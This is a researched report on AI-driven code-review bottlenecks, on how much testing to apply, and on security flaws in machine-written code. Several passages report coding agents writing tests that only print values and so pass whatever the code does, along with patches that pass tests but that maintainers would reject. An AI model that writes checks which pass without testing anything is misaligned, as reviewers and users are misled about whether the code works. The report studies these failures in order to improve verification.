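The November labour figures also seem to support the view that each PR needed more review work than before. Review labour grew faster than the number of PRs, so waits should not have grown if the work per PR had stayed the same. This inference is weak if the labour estimate reflects time spent reviewing, because harder reviews alone would then raise the estimate.

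Reviewers may also have become stricter. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer, interviewed by Chen and Stratton, whose company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused outages. Only one senior person could approve changes on the engineer's project, and that person had time to look at the engineer's work about once a week. Such a rule can lengthen waits and increase the number of PRs sent back even if the drafts are no worse than before.

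When He and colleagues compared AI-labelled PRs with other PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-labelled ones took about 15% longer to get a first human review and about 20% longer to go from that review to merge. Both kinds of PR faced roughly the same shortage of reviewers, so the shortage alone doesn't easily explain the difference. The AI-labelled PRs may have dealt with harder problems, or reviewers may have trusted them less. The researchers don't know how the company decided which PRs to label.

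Both kinds of PR went through the same number of correction rounds, although worse drafts should need more. AI-labelled PRs got about 9% more human comments, which the researchers interpret as reviewers engaging more, not authors having more to redo. However, a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

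Volume and draft quality probably both matter, but none of these studies can show how much each contributes. A team can learn more from its own records. If PRs wait longer for a first review but reviewers send back the same share, the team is short of reviewers. If the share sent back rises while PRs stay the same size, either the drafts are worse or the reviewers are stricter. To tell which, the team can have one reviewer judge a sample of older and newer PRs by the same checklist, with dates and authors hidden.

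### Why new reviewers add less than the sum suggests

The capacity calculation assumes that reviewers are interchangeable. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data, and concludes that a firm can't remove the bottleneck simply by hiring. Czerwonka and colleagues found that new reviewers make fewer useful comments, which supports this, although reviewers in their data had improved a good deal by their third review.

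Suppose 60 of the 310 weekly PRs change the billing code, which only two of the 15 reviewers know. Those two have 30 PRs each to review, while the other 13 have about 19. The team-wide average of 21 matches neither group's load, and billing changes will wait the longest. A team should therefore calculate the review load separately for each part of the system, counting only the people who can judge changes to it. Training a third billing reviewer would reduce the billing load to 20 PRs each, whereas hiring someone who reviews only other code would leave it at 30.

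### How much more software better review could release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI through the later stages of production. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

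After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, they wrote 741% more lines of code and submitted 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases (packaged versions of a program for people to use). Most of the drop, from 741% to 65%, happens before review. Review can explain at most the drop from 65% to 20%, and decisions about what to release and when may also contribute to it. The data come mainly from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

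Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work at the next stage. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, and a value near zero means that it hardly can. With equal weights on the two inputs, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the formula is

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

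where C is the amount of code arriving and H the human effort at the next stage, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if the code has doubled and human effort then rises by half, output reaches 1.68 times its original level. Once agents are producing plenty of code, an hour of reviewing can therefore be worth much more than another hour of generating.

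Chen and Stratton reach a similar conclusion with a simulation in the November version. According to Woodruff, software output in the simulation grows 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. A five-year projection depends heavily on its model, so the finding that output grows more with faster review is more credible than the exact percentages.

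Before adding reviewers, a team should check that its changes are waiting for review, because they may also be waiting for the servers that run the tests. Academic evidence on this is lacking, but an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites data from CircleCI, which runs tests and builds for software teams. Across 28 million runs, activity was heavy in the separate copies where developers try out changes, but flat or falling in the main shared code. The same article reports that in June 2026 Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks, and singled out continuous integration, the automated building and testing of changes. CircleCI and Anthropic both sell products to teams with this problem.

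### Who bears the cost

An author who submits a change without explaining it saves a few minutes, but the reviewer spends longer than that working out its purpose. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer takes on when a change arrives without a rationale, evidence that someone checked it, or someone to maintain it after it is merged. Even a correct change can leave the reviewer with a lot of this work. If a change is unfinished, its author can keep this work small by stating clearly what is missing.

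A survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries found that reviewers are willing to review an AI-written PR if it has a limited scope and reasons that fit the project, if someone has tested it beyond the automatic checks, and if the author answers questions and will maintain the code afterwards. Without these signs, reviewers are more likely to postpone the PR, pass it to someone else or reject it. The answers are self-reported and partly based on hypothetical cases, so they don't measure how many hours reviewers lose. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, discussed earlier, also had 239 respondents, so it may draw on the same survey.

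If a third of the 310 PRs arrive without an explanation and each takes the reviewer an extra 10 minutes, the team loses about 17 hours a week, more than an hour per reviewer. A rule that sends such PRs straight back to their authors would recover most of that time without hiring anyone.

Many open-source projects, which cannot control how many people send them changes, have adopted rules of this kind. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require human involvement and 51% require disclosure.

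Such defences can also hurt newcomers. A study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, also cited in the survey paper, found that projects merged an 18% lower share of one-time contributors' PRs than the researchers estimated they otherwise would have. Reviewers in the survey said they judge newcomers more by how they take part in the current review than by their profile or reputation, so careful beginners still have a chance to contribute. A company that limits what its junior developers may submit faces a similar trade-off, since they also learn from having their code reviewed.

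### What to count

To see which parts of its review process are getting worse, a team can use the records in its review tool to calculate PRs per reviewer, review coverage, the share of reviews that are substantive, and review latency.

PRs per reviewer is the number of PRs submitted in a week divided by the number of people who reviewed any. The median number of reviews per person should be reported with it, because a few people often do much of the reviewing. He et al. used medians for this reason. The maximum is also useful because it shows who the team depends on most.

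Coverage is the share of merged PRs reviewed by at least one person other than the author. A team has to exclude bots before calculating it. At the company in the study, bots produced about 38% of the review records and about half of the comments, so an unfiltered count could have shown coverage rising while human review was falling.

The team should calculate the share of PRs that get a substantive review out of all PRs, including those nobody reviewed. In the study, this share fell by almost half, from 39% to 21%. Among reviewed PRs alone, it fell from about 44% to 31%, which looks milder because the unreviewed PRs are left out. The measure stops working once it becomes a target, because anyone can add an empty comment.

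Latency is most informative when measured in two parts, from submission to the first human review and from that review to the merge. A team should track the 90th percentile as well as the median, because a few very long waits can block other work. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine out of ten pull requests are finished. The team should also calculate latency separately for pull requests that got a substantive review.

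At the company, the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026 because fewer PRs were getting a substantive review. For PRs that did get one, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Woodruff expects that pressure on teams will produce this kind of drop in the overall figure, since approval times on a dashboard fall whether reviewers have become faster or have stopped reading.

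He et al. recommend setting targets for coverage and depth alongside any output target, and deciding in advance which PRs may go through without human review. In the example, someone would have to choose which 99 of the 310 PRs will get no human review.

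## Matching testing effort to a system's complexity and stakes

A team can safely skip human review of a change only if it learns enough about the change from testing. A few test runs may be enough for a script that sorts logs, while thousands can miss faults in a payment system. The amount of testing needed depends on how many ways the code can behave and how much harm a wrong result would do.

### Counting the paths through one routine

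In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed a measure of how much decision-making a single routine contains. Its cyclomatic complexity is

edges − nodes + 2,

where the nodes are the routine's steps and the edges are the possible moves from one step to the next. Suppose the online shop takes 5% off business customers' invoices over 1,000 euros, and this routine works out the amount:

```
def discount(total, is_business):
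    rate = 0
    if is_business:
        if total > 1000:
            rate = 0.05
    return total * rate
```

The five lines after the first are the nodes. Each of the two "if" lines has two exits, the two lines that set the rate have one each, and the last line has none because it ends the routine. That makes six edges, so the complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. For a routine like this, the complexity is always the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one.

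Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, recommend as many tests as the complexity figure, chosen so that they exercise each decision independently of the others. Here the three tests would be a private customer, a small business invoice and a large business invoice. The figure is a minimum, because ten "if" lines in a row have a complexity of only 11 but 1,024 possible paths.

Watson and McCabe also show why running every line isn't enough. They tested a faulty function on the text strings X, A and ABCX. All three tests passed, and together they ran every statement and took every branch. Two more tests, AB and AC, gave wrong answers. The function failed when a string had different numbers of Bs and Cs, and the first three strings each had equal numbers.

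More complex routines tend to contain more errors, so many organisations limit a routine's cyclomatic complexity. McCabe originally proposed a limit of 10, and Watson and McCabe accept up to 15 for teams with experienced staff and a thorough test plan. They also describe a developer who divided the complexity by the number of branches in multiway decisions, a formula that could bring a routine from 90 down to 10 if someone added a ten-branch statement that did nothing. A coding agent given a limit of 10 can meet it more legitimately by splitting a long routine into short ones, but the code still contains the same decisions, and the new routines have to work together.

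### Combinations of parts and settings

Ten components have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 20 components have 190. The number of combinations of on/off settings grows faster, from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten settings to more than a million for 20.

Pairwise testing reduces this number by covering every combination of values for any two settings, instead of every combination of all of them. With three settings in the online shop, four tests are enough where a full set would need eight:

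| Test | Business customer | Foreign address | Voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no test has a business customer with a foreign address and a voucher, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that 67% of the failures in one NASA application each needed only a single parameter value to trigger them. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93% of the failures, and up to three for 98%. In all the software studied, which included medical devices, a browser and a server, no failure needed a combination of more than six values. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei estimate that pairwise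 testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs or more, and consider it insufficient where failure would be critical.

Covering larger combinations is often practical. For ten on/off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three. For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding settings therefore adds few tests, but raising t by one multiplies the number by about v. With ten settings of four values each, covering every combination of three takes over 900 random tests, but only 151 well-chosen ones.

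NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six variables and calls this "effectively exhaustive", because in several studies it caught every fault that exhaustive testing did. That result depends on how failures are distributed, and the evidence comes from older, human-written software. Faults in machine-written code may or may not follow the same pattern.

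The method also depends on people choosing good test values. An invoice total can take millions of values, so someone has to pick a few to stand for the rest, and if nobody picks exactly 1,000 euros, no combination will include it. Someone must also know the right answer for each test, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Kuhn and colleagues suggest adding checks to the code for conditions that must always hold, such as a discount never exceeding the total. In tests of smart cards, this approach found 80% to 90% of the errors.

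### How much harm a failure could do

In civil aviation, the amount of testing rises with the harm a failure could cause. The industry body RTCA published the standard DO-178C in 2011, and regulators generally accept it as a basis for approving airborne software. Developers assess what a failure of each piece of software could do to the aircraft, and the answer sets its level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
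|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every statement, every decision outcome, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | Every statement and every decision outcome |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | No coverage requirement |

Suppose the discount routine made its decision in one line, "business customer and total over 1,000". Level B would need only two tests, such as a business invoice for 2,000 euros and a private one for 500. Both would pass even if the code ignored the type of customer. Level A would need at least three tests: a business invoice for 2,000, a business invoice for 500 and a private invoice for 2,000. The second and third each differ from the first in one condition, and each changes the answer. A decision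 with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests at Level A, which for large n is far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to cover every combination.

DO-178C also requires developers to derive tests from written requirements. If those tests leave some code untested, either a requirement or a test is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checks.

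Testing everything to Level A would cost too much, so it helps to design a system with as few critical parts as possible and to make their failures as harmless as possible. Developers of industrial machinery do this because a less critical part needs only a less demanding safety rating. An online shop could, for example, keep all refunds in one small service with a daily limit. An error elsewhere in the shop then couldn't pay out more than that limit, and the shop could concentrate its most expensive tests on the refund service.

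Few web companies have a formal scale of harm. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, recommends that if machine-written code touches login, payments, secrets or untrusted input, a person work out how someone might attack it and the team run a security tool over it before merging. This rule is easy to apply but covers only some kinds of harm. For example, the code that causes a wrong dose in a hospital's prescription software may not touch any of the four.

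### When the model writes its own tests

An agent can write 50 tests in a few minutes, but they are weak evidence that the code is correct if the agent misunderstood the task. Suppose the request was for a discount on invoices above 1,000 euros before tax, and the agent applied the threshold to the total including tax. An invoice for 900 euros plus 20% tax comes to 1,080 euros, so the code wrongly gives a discount. The agent's test expects that discount and passes. More tests from the same agent would probably repeat the mistake.

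A model that tests its own code may overlook the same unusual cases in both the code and the tests. People do this too. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that developers who don't think of an unusual case when testing probably didn't think of it when writing the code. The best protection is to have someone who knows the business write down a few expected results before the agent starts. Having a different model write the tests may help, but an ambiguous request can mislead both models.

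Agents' tests can also pass without checking anything. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, 2026) analysed 5,000 recorded runs by agents using six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The agents' test files contained many more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Printing helps an agent see what its code is doing, but a test that only prints will pass whatever the value is. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files and still solved almost as many tasks as the best model, so the number of tests an agent writes is a poor guide to whether its change is right.

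*REAgent* (2026) measured whether such tests were correct. A test meant to reproduce a bug had to fail on the faulty code and pass after the project's own fix, while tests of existing behaviour always had to pass. When a model wrote tests without further guidance, only 13% were correct. A method that involved working out the requirements first and then revising the tests over several rounds raised the average to between 23% and 46%, and more rounds gave more correct tests. The researchers were evaluating their own method, and newer models may do better, but even at the highest average, more than half the tests were wrong.

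### Planting faults to test the tests

A team can use mutation testing to check how well its tests detect faults. A tool makes one small change to the code at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, the fault has been caught. If they all pass, the team may need another test for that part of the code.

In the discount routine, the tool might change "total > 1000" to "total >= 1000". An invoice for exactly 1,000 euros would then get a discount it shouldn't. Tests on invoices of 500 and 2,000 euros miss this fault because they pass on both versions. A test that expects no discount at exactly 1,000 euros passes on the original and fails on the altered version. The same method exposes tests that only print results, because they miss every planted fault that doesn't crash the program.

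It is also more informative than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Osmani mentions that some teams require coverage above 70% before merging, but a test that only prints output raises coverage as much as one that checks the answer.

The tool has to rerun the tests for every planted fault. With 200 faults and a test suite that takes two minutes, that takes nearly seven hours on one machine, so it makes sense to plant faults only in the lines a PR changes. Some planted faults don't change what the program does, and a person may have to pick these out.

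Mutation testing can't reveal a misread request, though. In the tax example, the agent's tests could catch every planted fault and still check for the wrong discount, because the tool only measures whether tests detect changes to the existing code.

### Patches that pass tests but that maintainers would reject

Human-written tests leave gaps too. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without being told who or what wrote them.

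Maintainers can disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written PRs that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its PRs accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written PRs that passed the tests.

Some of the rejections were for code quality problems that a test of behaviour would never catch, such as long-winded code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. In other cases the PR broke something else or didn't fix the issue, and the tests had missed it.

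The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the share may be different today. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor could have revised the PR after feedback. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only the leading models. The original fixes averaged about 17 changed lines. An earlier METR comparison used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code, so the two studies can't show whether the gap grows with the size of the change.

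Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that tests from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. This seemed rare in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed pull requests that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid pull request for only one issue.

### Testing for what must never happen

Ordinary tests check that a program does what it should, but security depends on the program never doing certain things, and the list of those things has no obvious end. A test of the shop's invoice page might log in as a customer, open that customer's invoice and check the total. That test would pass even if the customer could open everyone else's invoices by changing the number in the web address.

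Coverage doesn't reveal this flaw because the code that would prevent it is missing. Watson and McCabe warn that tests based on the code may overlook such omissions. Leaving out a permission check also removes a decision, so the routine looks simpler and needs fewer tests.

A developer can add a test in which one customer requests another's invoice and the system must refuse. Such tests cover the attacks someone has thought of, and the next section describes the flaws most worth testing for. To look for other attacks, a team can have software generate the attempts.

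In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For the invoice page, the rule could be that no customer sees another customer's invoice. The tool would try many combinations of customer and invoice number, including ones that nobody would think to write down.

Maaz and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, had an agent write such tests for over 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed rules, tested them and reported what looked like bugs. In the numerical package NumPy, it found a function that should always return positive numbers but sometimes returned negative ones because of a rounding problem. The agent's own fix for this bug was wrong.

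The agent produced 984 bug reports, and the researchers checked 50 by hand. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. When a model ranked the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were real. For a later batch, three experts reviewed each serious candidate, taking an hour per bug on average. One bug the researchers reported turned out to be intended behaviour. The function put Easter on a day other than Sunday because of a difference between calendars. So the agent saves people from thinking up test inputs, but they still have to decide what the code should do.

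Fuzzing needs even less of this knowledge. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes, which nearly always indicate a bug. In the Lobsters forum discussion *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the creator of the fuzzer afl-fuzz recalls that fuzzers found tens of thousands of bugs in critical software. Fuzzing suits code that reads files or messages from strangers, where a malformed input can make a program overwrite its own memory. It won't catch the open invoice page, which shows the wrong customer's invoice without crashing.

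A fuzzer can also run for days without reaching a fault. If only one of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers causes a crash, a purely random fuzzer trying 10,000 a second would take about five days on average to find it. Many fuzzers do better by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code, but a week without a crash still doesn't prove that there is no fault.

### Proving that a fault cannot occur

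A formal proof covers all inputs at once by reasoning about the code. In the discount routine, the rate can only be 0 or 0.05, so the discount on any invoice with a total above zero is between zero and 5% of that total. For real software, such proofs used to take experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a much faster way to formally verify software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem took existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries and turned each test into a claim that the program exits normally on every input of less than 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a small trusted program inside the proof tool Rocq checked each step. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the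 work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's Russian-language news article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overrun a block of memory. Anthropic sells Claude, but the proof checker's results don't depend on anyone's opinion of Claude.

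The 123 libraries may still contain bugs, because the guarantee covers only 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. Some of the code also needed repairs before Claude could prove anything about it. Each proof assumes that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program on the far more common x86 design. Zellic, the security firm where Leip works, believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

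Proofs could eventually replace some human review. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The model can make any number of mistakes while writing the proof, because the checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again.

But the checker only establishes that the code matches the claim, and somebody has to decide whether it is the right claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and say which properties they have proved. People still need to review the definitions and the model of the machine, though not the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that writing the specification is now the hard part. Their employer sells verification services and gains from that view, but the tax example supports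 it. If the specification also puts the threshold at 1,000 euros including tax, a proof will confirm the wrong discount for every invoice.

How much review a proof saves therefore depends on the property being proved. "The program never crashes" is the same short claim for every library, so people can examine it once and reuse it. The rules for who may see which invoice are specific to one shop, so someone there has to get them right. Keles doubts that anyone could write a full specification for a user interface, where being correct is partly a matter of taste.

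### Setting a level for each part

No study has established how much testing each type of system needs. The table below is a judgement based on the methods above. Each row adds to the testing in the row before it.

| System | Complexity | Harm from a failure | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal script that sorts logs | A few decisions | Someone runs it again | A trial on real data, plus a few example tests with empty and malformed input |
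| Customer web application | Many routines and settings | Lost sales or leaked personal data | A test for each independent path in changed routines, combinations of two or three settings, attempts at forbidden actions, and fuzzing of uploaded files |
| Payment or control system | Many parts that affect one another | Stolen money or injuries | Combinations of four to six settings, a test of each condition's separate effect, expected results from someone other than the code's author, mutation testing, and proofs for a small critical core |

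More complex code doesn't always do more harm when it fails. A ten-line script that deletes old customer accounts has few paths, so it needs few tests, but someone other than its author should write down which accounts it may delete and run it on a copy of the data first. A complicated page of product recommendations may need many tests to work well, but a wrong suggestion does little harm, so the team can leave some combinations untested. Both might belong to the same online shop, so the team should set the level of testing separately for each part and check it again when a change gives a part access to money or personal data.

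## Security flaws to expect in machine-written code

Most flaws researchers find in machine-written code belong to a few familiar types, so a team can decide in advance which forbidden actions to test for.

### The main types of flaw

| Flaw | Example in the online shop | CWE |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The shop pastes a customer's search text into a database command, and text that contains a command of its own brings up other customers' data | 89 |
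| Missing permission check | A customer opens someone else's invoice by changing the number in the web address | 639 |
| Exposed secret | The password for the payment service is in the code, where anyone with a copy can read it | 798 |
| Weak cryptography | The shop scrambles stored passwords with an outdated method that an attacker can quickly reverse by guessing | 327 |
| Regular expression that hangs | One specially written email address keeps the server busy for hours | 1333 |
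| Invented dependency | The code installs a package whose name the model made up and an attacker has since registered | – |

In cross-site scripting, a type of injection, an attacker puts a small program in a product review, and it runs in the browser of everyone who reads the review. In log injection, an attacker submits text that contains a line break and a false log entry. Path traversal (CWE-22) is a related flaw in which an attacker uses a file name such as "../../passwords" to reach files outside the folder they are allowed to read.

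Permission flaws are harder to see because the code can look normal. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes one in Home Assistant, a home automization program. Human-written code published the error log as an ordinary file. Elsewhere in the program, ordinary files bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines would have had no reason to object.

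A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, which programs often use to check input such as email addresses. The pattern `(a+)+$` accepts text that ends in one or more groups of one or more a's. Text made of 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark doesn't match, but many programs try every way of dividing the a's into groups before rejecting the text. There are 2²⁹ ways, more than 500 million, and each additional "a" doubles the number.

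Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues in which 19.7% of the packages that 16 models recommended did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers reran the same prompts, 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can therefore collect these names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for a developer or an agent to install one. Newer models may invent fewer names, but a team can avoid the problem by installing only packages from an approved list.

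### How researchers count flaws

The published rates range from about 12% to over 80%, largely because researchers count in different ways.

Many studies give every model the same tasks and check the answers with a scanner. This makes the models comparable, but researchers choose tasks that have a tempting insecure solution, and much everyday code has none. The measured rate of flaws is therefore too high for code in general. It can also be too low for the tasks themselves, because the scanner may check only for the flaw each task was designed to provoke.

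Others run static analysis on real code that people have published. Scanners raise false alarms, though, for example when another part of the program has already made the input safe. They also miss flaws that have no recognisable pattern, such as a missing permission check. And researchers often can't be sure which lines a model produced.

A third approach is to attack the running program. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the flaw is real, so this method rarely overcounts flaws. It misses any flaw that nobody wrote an attack for, and it can't assess a program that doesn't run or that rejects the attacker's input for some unrelated reason.

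### Results on set tasks

In an early study of this kind, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot had generated.

The security company Veracode has since tested more than 100 models. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), they passed 56% of the tasks on average, almost the same as the 55% in its first report. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) added 11 models and used 80 tasks, which Veracode says cover four programming languages and four types of flaw. The prompts didn't mention security, and Veracode tested the models on their own, not as agents that can run and correct their code. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%.

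Pass rates varied widely by flaw. Veracode reports that models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of those on SQL injection, the database attack in the table, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting and 12% of those on log injection. The 56% average therefore depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose. A test with equal numbers of tasks on these four flaws would give about 49%, and one split equally between cryptography and SQL injection would give 85%. The differences between flaws are more useful to a reviewer, who should first check what happens to customers' text when the program displays or logs it. Pass rates also differed by programming language, at 63% for Python and 30% for Java.

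Veracode's averages by model size are 53%, 51% and 51%. An overall average can't be higher than every group's average, so the 56% must come from a different set of models or a different weighting. Veracode also sells products for finding and fixing these flaws. The 44% failure rate is for tasks that Veracode designed to test security. One of its summaries applies that rate to "half a codebase", although many parts of a program involve no security choice.

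Results for newer models from outside the company are similar. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 Python prompts about nine types of weakness. Two scanners found nothing wrong with 31% of the first drafts from Haiku 4.5, 35% from Sonnet 5, 47% from Sonnet 4.6 and 54% from Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor, so upgrading to a newer model won't necessarily produce safer code.

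### Flaws in public code

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found much lower rates. In February 2024, they searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and kept 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. In 586 of these, the search words were not in a comment. The scanner CodeQL flagged 861 of the remaining 7,117, or 12.1%. The share was 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript.

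The other 88% may still have been insecure, since CodeQL can't detect flaws in a program's logic. People may also have written some of the flagged code, because the researchers attributed everything after the comment to the model, and the first flaw was typically 43 lines below it. Programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be less experienced than most. More than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT versions from early 2024 or before, so the study is weak evidence about current agents.

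Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied pull requests (PRs) that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects up to August 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 675 security-related PRs from a set of 33,596. They ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change to count only new findings. Of the 675 PRs, 104 (15.4%) added at least one possible flaw, although many were meant to make the software safer.

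Semgrep reported 853 findings, and 306 of them were regular expressions that can hang (CWE-1333). The 15 rejected GitHub Copilot PRs that had any findings contained 289 of those 306, along with 92 of the 110 findings on operating-system commands and 40 of the 48 on exposed passwords and keys. Those 15 PRs account for about half of all the findings. Slow regular expressions are worth checking for, but the study doesn't show that agents write them often.

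Review did little to keep the flagged PRs out. According to the study's figures for each agent, Semgrep had flagged about 14% of the merged PRs and 13% of the rejected ones. Reviewers may have recognised some of the findings as false alarms, and they often rejected PRs for reasons unrelated to security. But 51 PRs with new findings were merged. Running the same scanner before merging would at least have brought those findings to someone's attention.

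### Code that works but isn't secure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often code passes its ordinary tests but is still insecure. Its benchmark, SusVibes, uses 186 features of real open-source projects. A human programmer had written each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. They then ran the project's ordinary tests, along with security tests based on the later fix. They had checked the security tests by hand so that a different but equally safe solution would pass.

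The agent that solved the most tasks, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of them. Only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about four in five of the working ones had a security flaw. One task was to write a password check for the web framework Django. The agent's version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, instead of taking as long as a real check. An attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. An ordinary test of right and wrong passwords would miss this flaw.

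Endor Labs, another security company, has tested newer agents on an extended version with 200 tasks. The older results below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from Compagna, who writes for the company, with those for GPT-6 Astra published in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
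|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Endor Labs doesn't count a solution if it finds that the model recalled or looked up the published fix. For Fable 5.1, this lowered the share of all tasks with secure solutions from 41.3% to 37.4%, and a post four days later puts the share at 36.9%. The company also excludes a few tasks whose security tests require details nobody could reasonably guess.

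Newer agents are clearly doing better on security, while Veracode found that security has stalled. Both can be right, because Veracode gave short tasks to models on their own and didn't mention security, whereas Endor Labs asked agents to follow good security practice and let them read the whole project. Even so, more than half of the best agents' working solutions failed the security tests, on tasks that a person had already got wrong.

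### Asking for secure code

A general reminder to write secure code gives a model little guidance. Zhao and colleagues included one in their main experiment. When they also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to choose the likely weaknesses itself, it picked about seven types per task and still often missed the right one. Security improved about as much as when the researchers named the weakness, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%.

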